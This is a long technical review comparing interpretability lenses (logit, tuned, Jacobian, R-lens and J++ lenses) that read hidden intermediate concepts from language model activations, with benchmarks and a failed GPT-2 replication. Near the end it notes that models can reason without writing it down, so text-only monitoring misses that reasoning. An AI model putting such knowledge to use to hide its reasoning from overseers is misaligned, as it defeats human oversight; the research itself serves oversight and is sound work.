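The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians from thousands of prompts, even though the Jacobian from a single prompt is the best linear description of how the model responds to small changes in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a concept with how it is using the concept in that prompt. If a prompt asks for the opposite of *big*, strengthening *big* might raise the score of *small*. In most other prompts, it would presumably raise the scores of *big* and similar words. A lens should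 list *big* in both cases.

Averaging helps because effects that differ between prompts tend to cancel. If adding one unit of some direction changes the final activation by (1, 1) in one prompt and by (1, −1) in another, the average change is (1, 0), which keeps the first component because both prompts share it and cancels the second.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a formula. For any direction v of length one,

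length of J v = average size of the effect × lag coherence × context coherence

Lag coherence measures how well the effects agree at different distances from the source, and context coherence measures how well they agree across prompts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, each effect has length 1.41 and their average has length 1, so the context coherence is 0.71. The J-lens favours directions whose effects are strong, steady over the following tokens and similar across contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something steady, and the type of word as an example of something that changes so fast that averaging removes it.

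They tested this on held-out text in four open models. The directions that the J-lens matrix amplified most had the largest effects and the highest coherence, and both declined steadily as amplification decreased. In every model, J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones. The directions along which activations vary most also had surprisingly large effects, so the J-lens is not the only way to find such directions. On Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the J-lens directions from about the fifth direction on.

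Averaging can hide strong effects. In the previous section's example, where the final value is h + h², the derivative is 1 + 2h. At h = −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, it equals −2, 0 and 2, so the average is zero. An averaged lens would show no effect of h on the output, although a small change in h has a strong effect at two of the three points. Regression gave the same flat line for these points, so Hewitt's objection that later layers are nonlinear also applies to the J-lens.

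Something similar happens in real models. Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, with those of individual Jacobians. In all four models, the average did not resemble the individual matrices. As an example of what the average leaves out, they give an instruction such as "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process everything that follows.

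Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of ω-J-lenses to keep effects that the ordinary average removes. These lenses weight the target positions by a wave before adding them up. At one extreme, the weights alternate between −1 and +1 from one token to the next, so steady effects cancel and effects that flip sign with every token add up. So far, the researchers have demonstrated these lenses only on small artificial tasks.

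### Why count later positions?

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why the lens measures effects at later positions. Once the model recognises the name at "Jordan", it looks up many facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the prompt shows which of them is relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", so strengthening its representation there has an effect a few tokens later, after "of". A lens that measured effects only at the source position would miss this.

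How much this contributes in practice is less clear. Nanda reads Gurnee and colleagues' tests as showing that versions limited to the source position barely beat the logit lens, so that nearly all of the J-lens's advantage comes from later tokens. Yan, Ding and colleagues, in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, got a more mixed result on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They counted the cells of the layer-by-position grid in which a known hidden concept was among the top ten tokens:

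| Pairs of positions in the average | Six tasks, mean | Multi-step facts | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Source and target the same | 17.1 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Source and target different | 15.0 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

For multi-step facts, leaving out the same-position pairs does not lower the count, but leaving out the later positions lowers it by about a fifth. For arithmetic, including the later positions does not raise the count. The best choice of target positions therefore seems to depend on what one is looking for. A possible reason is that a fact such as Jordan's sport is often useful later in the text, while an intermediate sum mostly matters where the model is calculating.

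Yan and colleagues also found that position pairs contribute very unequally to the average. They measured each Jacobian's "energy", the sum of its squared entries, and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In some of these pairs, the source and target positions were the same or neighbouring. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

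They then rebuilt the lens from only the highest-energy pairs. Keeping the top 20% raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1 cells, keeping the top half left it unchanged, and keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. So the weak pairs seem to add mostly noise, though keeping too few pairs seems to lose useful information. The test used a single model and lenses fitted on 200 examples, so the exact cut-off probably won't carry over to other models.

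### Derivative against regression

The tuned lens, like the regression lens, is fitted to predict. It tends to list the answer without the intermediate step, which the J-lens often lists. A toy example shows how using a derivative can cause this difference.

Suppose a model has to output the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Let s be the amount of *spider* in a middle-layer activation. The later layers leave *spider* unchanged and add two units of *eight* whenever s is above 0.5. Suppose also that s is 1 in prompts about spiders and 0 in all others.

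| | *spider* at the end | *eight* at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts (s = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Spider prompts (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Regression slope | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative, at s = 0 and at s = 1 | 1 | 0 |

A regression lens learns to associate *eight* with *spider* because *eight* always accompanies *spider* in the data. Given the activation s = 1, it ranks *eight* first and *spider* second. The derivative of *eight* with respect to s is zero, because raising s from 1 to 1.01 leaves the model above the threshold, and raising it from 0 to 0.01 leaves it below. The J-lens therefore lists only *spider*, which does change with s.

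Nanda gives a verbal version of this argument. If an activation represents basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will represent, including whatever the later layers work out from basketball. The derivative shows which tokens would become more likely if the activation represented basketball infinitesimally more strongly. A change that small can't switch any nonlinear step on or off, so in Nanda's view the J-lens shows what is in the activation without any further processing.

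This explanation is good, but it covers only steps that behave like a switch. A lens based on derivatives skips over a linear step just as a regression does. If a later layer instead added 2s units of *eight* for every value of s, the derivative would be 2, the same as the regression slope, and both lenses would rank *eight* above *spider*.

The argument also holds only if activations stay away from the threshold. Suppose that s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that *eight* rises linearly from 0 to 2 as s goes from 0.45 to 0.55. Only 3.5% of activations fall in this range, but the slope there is 20, so the average derivative is 0.035 × 20 = 0.70. The regression slope is also 0.70, so the J-lens no longer has an advantage.

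This is no accident of the numbers. Yan and colleagues use a classical result, Stein's lemma, to show that if activations have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the least-squares regression matrix. For other distributions, the two differ by

W\* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − average of f(h)) · r(h)ᵀ

Here W\* is the regression matrix, f(h) is the final activation averaged over the same and later positions, and r(h) measures how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian near h.

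Yan and colleagues count this gap as an error because they judge the J-lens by how well it approximates the best linear prediction of the final activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so regression poorly describes what the J-lens does. The gap is what makes the J-lens useful for finding hidden steps. In the spider example, it is the difference between 2 and 0, and without it the J-lens would also skip to the answer.

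The J-lens and the tuned lens also differ in how they handle correlations in text. Texts that mention a spider often mention a web a few words earlier, and later layers may copy *web* from that earlier position into the final activation. The tuned lens's regression would then associate *spider* with *web*. The J-lens's derivative wouldn't, because strengthening *spider* at one position leaves the earlier mention of a web unchanged. This is why the J-lens is called causal and the tuned lens correlational. The causal claim is about the effects of small changes, averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that *spider* caused the answer in a particular prompt.

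### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing that a list of words could express, or they hold something expressible that the J-lens misses.

Gurnee and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They compare the early layers to the brain's sensory processing before conscious perception, and find that coherent words appear only after these layers. But one of their measurements fits the second explanation at least as well. In the early layers, the J-lens vectors for all tokens lie in a subspace with few dimensions, nearly at right angles to the vectors of the logit lens and the tuned lens. Anything an activation holds outside that subspace cannot affect the readout, even if it is useful to the model.

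Yan and colleagues also blame the lens. In Qwen3-8B, they estimated the errors caused by nonlinear layers and by non-Gaussian activations. Both were largest far from the output and shrank towards the last layers. They argue that when errors are as large as those in the first layers, the mapped activation no longer means what a final activation would mean. Such errors could make a lens fail to read content in an activation, but they don't show that the activation contains any.

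### The R-lens: changing the backward pass

The R-lens tries to read the early layers by correcting the derivative. Its developers suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through more layers, which would make the J-lens worst at the layers farthest from the output. They kept the averaging but changed the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

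Each of the three rules deals with one kind of nonlinear operation. The table shows what happens when an ordinary derivative is multiplied by the full input, which is how a lens uses it, and what happens under the rule:

| Operation | Input | True output | Derivative × input | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (here, dividing by length) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
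| SiLU, which is x · sigmoid(x) | 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Product of two branches | 2 and 3 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Normalisation is the most striking case. Making the vector (3, 4) slightly longer doesn't change its normalised version at all, so the derivative in that direction is zero, and multiplying it by the vector itself gives nothing. The first rule treats the length as a constant 5, and the full output comes back. (In a real model, the residual stream also carries the activation around each normalisation, so the loss is never total.)

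SiLU, a smooth function that many models use in their MLPs, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The second rule treats this factor as a constant. The third rule applies to MLPs that multiply the outputs of two branches. An ordinary derivative attributes the whole product to each branch, which counts it twice, so the rule attributes half to each.

In every row, the rule makes the product of slope and input equal to the true output. This addresses the oddity in the J-lens formula, which multiplies a whole activation by a matrix meant for small changes. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) takes a related idea further by describing models of up to 70 billion parameters as nearly exact linear maps, each valid for one fixed input. The R-lens can't be exact in this way because it averages over many inputs and leaves attention unchanged.

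The change adds almost no computation. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, the model's forward computation stays identical to the last bit and only the derivatives change. Each lens in the collection was fitted on just 25 prompts. Some models need extra rules. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many MLPs (the experts), the R-lens also freezes the choice of experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has several parallel residual streams, it freezes the mixing between them.

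The R-lens's developers report several concepts that it finds much earlier than the J-lens:

| Position | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sushi* in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" | *Japan* | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| *Jordan* in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | *basketball* | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| the misspelling "aganst" | *against* | first at layer 4 | never at this position |
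| *Verona* | *Italy* | first around layer 5 | below rank 1,000 |

The early readouts also contain far fewer junk tokens, such as rows of asterisks or stray word fragments. When they don't show a useful concept, they often show the current word or a closely related one, such as *fifth* when the current word is "fourth".

The gain over the J-lens was largest on the biggest model and absent on the smallest ones. This family of lenses may work poorly on small models. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, even the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at nearly every layer.

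### The J++ lens: choosing what to average

New versions of the J-lens have appeared quickly, and by late November *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) included a family tree of them. The J++ lens, from Anthropic's fellows programme, builds directly on the R-lens. The J-lens weights all source positions equally. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) attributes part of the lens's noise to this weighting, because some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average.

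Their remedy is to sort each layer's activations into clusters of similar ones and compute a separate matrix for each cluster. A weighted sum then combines them:

J++ matrix = w₁ J₁ + w₂ J₂ + … + w_K J_K

This sum would equal the ordinary average if each weight were the cluster's share of all positions. The J++ lens instead learns the weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The method also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out junk tokens at the end. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without further changes.

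Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds hidden concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

The clustering fits well with what Yan and colleagues found, since in both cases a lens improves when its average excludes most of the noise. But Yan and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest derivatives, regardless of their readouts, while the J++ lens drops the clusters with poor readouts, which requires a standard for a good readout. The learned weights also bring back a little of the training that the J-lens had avoided. A few weights per layer are much less able to learn the answer than the tuned lens's millions of parameters, but they could still bias the lens towards the kinds of concept that people already know to look for.

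The token filter calls for more caution, because removing junk tokens from a list moves the remaining ones up. An early layer can then look more readable even though the lens has extracted nothing new from it. Of these changes, only the improvements to the matrix matter for the dispute over early layers.

### Do early layers hold readable content?

The R-lens's developers think early layers clearly contain something a lens can find. They are right at least that a noisy J-lens readout isn't evidence that a layer is empty, because another fixed matrix can recover *Italy* from an activation where the J-lens ranks *Italy* below a thousand other tokens.

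The R-lens doesn't always improve results. *U-Space* (2026) tested both lenses at every layer on a task about uncertainty in language models, averaged over four benchmarks. Their results were closely correlated, and the R-lens brought no improvement in the early layers. This may be because of the kind of information the task involves. Every example in the R-lens table is a fact about the word or name at that position, such as the country of sushi, Jordan's sport, or the correct spelling of "aganst". Whether the model is uncertain depends on much more of the text, and the first few layers may not have computed it yet.

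Even for *sushi*, the readout has two possible explanations. Layer 2 may already represent Japan, or it may represent only *sushi*, and the lens's matrix may include the step from *sushi* to *Japan* that later layers carry out. The second case would be a linear version of the spider example, with a derivative skipping ahead as a regression does. It is a real possibility, because Gurnee and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians to build this kind of lookup, including a matrix that takes the model's representation of *Miles Davis* to *trumpet*. The R-lens may be more open to this problem than the J-lens, because freezing parts of the computation means that its matrix is no longer a true derivative, so the argument about switches doesn't automatically apply to it.

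The developers' checks can't rule this out. They trained linear probes to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as famous athletes, and looked for the earliest layer at which the probes were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the J-lens, and for landmarks it was earlier than that layer. But a probe that has seen "Michael Jordan" in training can succeed by recognising the name, without any representation of basketball.

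They also removed the lens vectors of intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers and had each model answer 30 two-step questions. On most models, accuracy fell more when the vectors came from the R-lens than from the J-lens. This shows that the models need something along those directions, but removing the early vector for *Japan* would damage the answer even if that vector were partly made of *sushi*.

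A sharper test would fit a direction for *Japan* on words such as "samurai" and "Kyoto", then check whether it also works for "sushi", a word left out of the fit. Success at layer 2 would be good evidence that the layer has a common representation of the country. Without such a test, the early *Japan* result shows that a fixed matrix can map this activation to the right country, but not that the model itself has already identified the country by that layer.

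## Which lens best recovers a known hidden concept?

Single examples such as *Japan* for "sushi" can't show which lens works best, because anyone who looks through enough grids will find a cell that favours their own lens. A fair comparison needs many prompts, each with a hidden concept written down before anyone looks at a readout. Gurnee and colleagues built such a test for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the R-lens's developers later wrote their own version.

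### How the test scores a lens

To complete each prompt, the model must work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the concept is *Mars*. The researchers choose one position in the prompt, apply the lens to the activation there at every layer, and record the concept's rank. They use only single-token concepts because a lens ranks individual tokens.

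A concept counts as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. Suppose *Mars* ranks 400th at layer 10, first at layer 20 and 30th at layer 30. Only the best of these ranks matters, so the lens has recovered *Mars* for every k from 1 upwards. The table compares two invented lenses on four prompts:

| | Best rank on each prompt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Area under the curve |
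|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 1, 1, 100, 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.58 |
| Lens B | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

The last column turns the whole curve into one number. Plot pass@k against log k, from k = 1 up to some maximum K, and divide the area under the curve by log K, so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. A concept with best rank r then contributes

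1 − log r / log K

or nothing if r is above K, and the score is the average contribution. With K = 1,000, a best rank of 1 is worth 1, a rank of 10 is worth two thirds and a rank of 100 is worth one third. Lens A therefore scores (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.58.

Whether B is the better lens depends on how far down the list one reads. On the logarithmic scale, moving a concept from 1,000th to 100th place counts as much as moving it from tenth to first, although hardly anyone reads as far as 100th place. At large k, a token is also more likely to make the list by chance. If a model has 60 layers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and the lists are random and independent, a given token has a 26% chance of appearing in the top 1,000 at some layer and a 0.3% chance of appearing in the top ten.

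The test doesn't penalize wrong tokens. A lens that put *Mars* in every list, whatever the text, would score perfectly on the planet prompt. Using many different concepts reduces this problem, because no short fixed list of words can cover them all.

### Six kinds of prompt

Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts. The examples below show the kind of item in each set. Most come from the R-lens version of the test.

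| Set | Example | Hidden concept | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | *Mars* | modest |
| Association | a woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up phones | *fame* | modest |
| Multilingual | "the opposite of 'big' is", in Spanish | *small*, in English | substantial |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = | *21*, then *42* | substantial |
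| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | *dog* | substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | *restaurant* | substantial |

The J-lens had the largest area on all six sets. The tuned lens trailed the other two and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, Gurnee and colleagues read the activation at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token gives little information about the content. A lens that favours the likely next token is therefore unlikely to list the concept.

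The multihop set contains only 50 concepts, so each is worth two percentage points of pass@k, and a modest lead there could be due to a handful of prompts. The substantial leads on four of the other sets are less likely to be due to chance, and all six leads favor the same lens.

Most of the J-lens's advantage comes between about 38% and 58% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's depth, where the J-lens starts to list intermediate concepts while the logit lens mostly does not. Over this range, the cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors for the same token rises from near zero to around 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely agree. From about 62% onwards the logit lens also lists useful concepts, and in the last few layers all three lenses give the model's next-token prediction.

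Under the any-layer rule, both lenses get full credit for a concept that stays in the activations until the logit lens begins to work, even though the J-lens listed it much earlier. On the planet prompt, the logit lens eventually shows *Mars*, which fits the J-lens's modest lead on multihop questions. Its larger leads on the other sets would make sense if their concepts tend to fade sooner, though the scores alone can't confirm that.

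In individual grids, the gap looks smaller than the word "substantial" suggests. On a multilingual prompt about opposites, both lenses listed *opposite* and then *big* or *large*, and the J-lens added *Chinese* one layer earlier. When the model was silently computing a sum, both listed *nine* and then *seven*, and the J-lens added *arithmetic* and *math* in the layers below. The difference was largest on a protein sequence and on a face drawn in punctuation marks, where the logit lens gave mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens a very useful tool in practice.

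### Next-token prediction reverses the order

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matched the model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens did best, as expected from its training. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens through most of the network.

They regard this as a feature of the J-lens. As its inventors, they have an interest in saying so, but the two tests do conflict. At the final full stop of the passage about the shopper, the most likely next tokens are presumably words that open a sentence, such as *She* or *The*. A perfect predictor would list those at every layer and rank *fame* far from the top. A lens that puts most of its probability on *fame* leaves less for *She*, which raises its KL divergence.

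The conflict is only partial, because a list of ten has room for both kinds of token, and the any-layer rule allows a lens to list the concept at one layer and the output at all the others.

Even so, a good next-token score is poor evidence that a lens can show hidden steps. A bad score isn't evidence of this either, because a lens that returned random tokens would also score badly.

### The R-lens on larger models

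The R-lens evaluation used five of the six kinds of prompt, leaving out order of operations. For the multihop and multilingual questions, it included only those that the tested model could answer, so a lens isn't penalized for missing a step that the model never took.

They also changed the scoring, computing pass@10 at each layer and averaging over layers instead of accepting the concept at any layer. If *Mars* ranks 400th, 1st and 30th at three layers, the any-layer rule gives a score of 1, but the average is one third. A lens gets a high average if the concept enters its top ten at an early layer and stays there.

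The R-lens's advantage on larger models comes from this measure. It beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. On the models where it won, it led over all layers and over the first half of them, and its lead grew with model size up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token.

The R-lens's lead would probably shrink under the any-layer rule. The R-lens's developers note that a concept it finds early usually appears in the J-lens's lists at later layers, with a few exceptions such as *Italy* for "Verona". They recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation through the layers, and less for detecting whether a concept is present.

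The trend with model size is also hard to extrapolate, because both the questions and the lens recipe vary between models. Larger models can answer harder questions, so the filtered question sets differ. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released lens for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model was the best performer among several variants, and it multiplies the derivative through the model's always-active expert by four. The lens for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has the special rules for experts switched off. If the developers picked the winning variant on the same questions they used for the comparison, they gave the R-lens an advantage that the J-lens didn't get. None of this explains away the R-lens's lead on nearly every model.

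A similar worry applies to the preliminary lead that Ayonrinde and Lindsey report for the J++ lens. That lead would be most convincing if it held on kinds of concept that were not used to learn the lens's weights.

A shared benchmark would reduce the need for these home-made comparisons. mischief recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses that aim to read a model's "global workspace", the set of concepts it is currently reasoning with. The post that introduces it also sets out what a good reader of that workspace should be able to do. These criteria are at least as useful as a ranking of lenses, because the tests above mostly measure whether a lens names one expected word, which is only part of reading a model's reasoning.

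### The failed replication on GPT-2

The strongest result against the J-lens comes from the two smallest versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The replicator rewrote the method to run on an ordinary Mac and checked the code in two ways. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J, and its derivatives matched the effects of small real changes to the network with a relative error below one in a million.

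The replicator then fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and compared it with the logit lens on two measures. The first was the rank of the model's own top next token, at each layer, over 60 new prompts. On the smaller model, the logit lens ranked this token higher at all 11 layers, with median ranks between 1 and 43. The J-lens's median ranks were in the thousands at early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two. On the larger model, the logit lens ranked the token higher at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses were nearly equal at the remaining layer, with ranks of 220 and 221.

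The second measure tested each lens on the tokens one to five positions later in the text. At layer 9 of the smaller model, the J-lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, although this measure should suit it because it counts effects on later positions. If these are differences in log probability, as the unit suggests, the logit lens gave the correct tokens at least about 3,000 times as much probability.

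Several attempts to rescue the J-lens on the smaller model followed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit on 150 sequences | Still behind at all 11 layers |
| Remove a constant that favours common tokens | At the first layer, the logit lens falls from rank 43 to 910 and the J-lens from 2,759 to 40,992; still behind at all 11 layers |
| Leave out the first 16 positions of each sequence, then the first 32 | Average early-layer rank improves from 8,320 to 1,937, then to 408; still behind at all 11 layers |
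| Keep only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries | Ahead at 7 of 11 layers |

The replicator inspected the tokens behind the last row's apparently strong result and found that only nine different tokens ever came first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The entries that remained after the cut belonged to dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have extreme values. A comma is often a decent guess at the next token, so a readout that doesn't depend on the text can score well on this measure. It would score badly on the six prompt sets, where the right answer is never a comma.

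### Why the J-lens lost

Too little data is the least convincing explanation. Ten sequences were enough on Sonnet 4.5, while increasing the number from 30 to 150 on GPT-2 barely changed the outcome. GPT-2 might need far more data than Sonnet, but we would still expect that increase to bring some improvement.

The choice of measure explains much more. The first measure tests next-token prediction, on which the J-lens also finished last in Anthropic's own experiments. A lens could fully correct for differences between layers and still rank *Mars* above *red*, which this measure would count as a mistake. So the loss doesn't directly test the claim that the J-lens corrects for those differences, although the replicator presents it that way.

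The second measure is harder to dismiss, but it scores probabilities instead of ranks. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a lens that gave every token the same probability would have an average log probability of −10.8 nats. The J-lens trailed by 8 nats, so it could match that score only if the method it was compared with gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 6%, which is a lot to expect for words up to five positions ahead. The J-lens therefore probably did worse than a uniform guess, by giving very high probabilities to the wrong tokens. That is a real failure, but part of it may be poor calibration. The ranking at those distances would have been more informative.

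The result probably also depends on the model. The logit lens first worked on GPT-2 and works unusually well there, so a correction adds little. The J-lens also seems to need to be computed differently for GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved its early ranks twentyfold on GPT-2, whereas leaving out the first several made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. Derivatives at the start of a sequence apparently distort GPT-2's average badly. Yan and colleagues found a related effect in Qwen3-8B, where a few special positions supplied much of the average's energy.

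It is unclear whether a model's size matters separately from its age. The replicator concludes that the J-lens's disadvantage grows with scale, but the second measure doesn't support this. On the larger model, the gap widened with distance, as the replicator stresses, from 5.0 nats at one token to about 7.3 at five, but it was below the smaller model's gap at every distance. Two models from 2019 are also weak evidence for a trend.

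The J-lens may well be useless on GPT-2. Its rank of 40,992 is much worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ordering, and no tweak brought it close to the logit lens without filling its list with commas. But neither measure involved a hidden concept, so the replication doesn't affect the six-set result. Repeating that test on GPT-2 would take some care, because such a small model can't answer many two-step questions. Misspelled words and rhymes would be easier to start with.

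### Other open models

The J-lens has done better on newer open models. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the Anthropic paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda also distinguishes the claim that models store some intermediate steps in a readable form from the claim that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding them. Results from both lenses support the first claim, so it doesn't depend on the second.

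The choice of lens can matter more for one model than for another of the same general type. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the J-lens and the logit lens to three models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Each model was told to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about "the heavy thud of a boot" hitting a sphere, and at layer 42 the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a share of 0.54. For the same activation, the logit lens returned punctuation fragments with shares of about 0.001. On another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already returned the right word everywhere, though with small shares, and the J-lens mainly increased those shares.

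Each example is a single cell chosen as typical of its model, and a larger share does not by itself mean a better reading. But in the first model the lenses list different tokens, and only the J-lens's list makes sense. In Huginn the activations are already close to the form of the unembedding matrix's usual input, so the logit lens alone would have been enough to find the sport. GPT-2 may resemble Huginn in this respect.

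The gap between GPT-2 and the 27-billion-parameter models would be easy to fill. *JLence* is a from-scratch version of the J-lens experiments that runs on a Mac, for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models of between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes six experiments that an AI model ran almost autonomously on a computing cluster. Those experiments address other questions, such as how far ahead in the text the J-lens's directions influence the output and when in training they form. With tools like these, running the same prompt sets and scoring on every size of one model family would be a modest project, and we would learn more about scale from it than from the existing results, which mix different models, recipes and measures.

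### Choosing a lens

The tuned lens suits someone who wants to know how early a model's output becomes predictable, but not someone looking for intermediate steps.

The logit lens is still the first lens to try on an unfamiliar model. It needs no fitting, and in later layers it shows much of the same content as the J-lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* counts fitting as the extra step in using the J-lens. So far there is no reason to use anything but the logit lens on GPT-2. If the logit lens gives noise in the middle layers, as it often does, the J-lens is the next one to try, and it has the best evidence for recovering hidden concepts in large recent models.

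The R-lens is most useful for finding the layer where a concept first appears, except on the smallest models. If the only question is whether the concept appears at all, the J-lens usually gives the same answer a few layers later. The J++ lens may replace both if its early results hold up. For help choosing a lens, mischief points to a decision table by the research programme MATS.

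## What have token lists shown that the output hides?

Claude Opus 4.5 completes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 and writes no working, but the J-lens lists in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include the intermediate results, 21 and 42. At the last position of the prompt, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent from the lists through roughly the first third of the model, then rise together. At about 71% of the model's depth, they separate in the order the calculation requires. First 21 reaches the top of the list, then 42 about eight percentage points of depth later, and finally 49 in the last layers.

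The early climb may mean only that the model has detected a sum, which would favour number tokens in general. The order in which the numbers reach the top is better evidence of separate steps, because each step depends on the one before it.

### Steps towards an answer

An intermediate fact can also appear in the token lists before the answer does. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered 25 of the 46 US questions correctly. On 92% of those, the state entered the J-lens's top five at an earlier layer than the capital, both read at the last position. The median layers were 23 for the state and 27 for the capital, out of 34. As a check, they looked for a state from a different question, which was in the top five for at most 16% of questions at any layer.

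In 77% of 30 questions about cities in other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised a direct link from these cities to their capitals. If so, the lists don't show a separate step of identifying the country because the model skips it.

The state can also be read at the city's position, and at much earlier layers. The J-lens ranked it in the top five from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. At *Dallas*, the top token remained *Dallas* until layer 28. The J-lens's matrix may be supplying the early link between city and state, as it may with *Japan* for "sushi".

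Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can check whether each pass completes one step of a problem. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied small looped transformers that follow a chain of relations from a starting entity. Training rewarded only the final answer, on inputs of up to 12 tokens. In one design, the logit lens always recovered the correct intermediate entity after each pass, even on inputs of 15 tokens, at the position where the model gives its answer. In another design, each entity became readable at the position of the relation that produced it.

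But the models sometimes got the right answer without readable intermediate steps. One task was to multiply a running number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, a running number of 3 gives 31, and a running number of 8 gives 81, which also leaves 31. A model that already has access to the 10 can therefore get the right result without distinguishing 3 from 8. When the divisor is a prime such as 11, different running numbers give different results unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11, and the lens recovered far more of the steps with prime divisors. This fits the idea that the models don't track distinctions that don't affect the answer, though a lens that fails on some kinds of activation could produce a similar gap.

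### Answers before the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it got right. They checked whether the final answer ranked first in the token list at any layer and position before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. They applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer.

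| Type of question | Answer first, logit lens | Answer first, J-lens | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps of deduction or tracking | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The test is generous, since a single cell anywhere in the question is enough. Outside the ordering puzzles, wrong answers had the same chances but almost never came first. In the ordering puzzles, the wrong answer was whichever of several other objects ranked best, so it had more chances than the right one. Its higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the model favored a wrong answer. Gemma seems to need its written steps for these puzzles.

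For the other types, the answer is often readable before the model writes its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit these early answers, so they can't tell whether the final answer depends on them or whether the model works it out again in the written reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anyone who monitors such a model only by reading its text will therefore miss more of that reasoning.

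### English words in other languages

Researchers found English words inside models processing other languages well before the J-lens. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models on prompts that contained no English, such as translations from French into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word often scored higher than the Chinese one, which overtook it only near the output.

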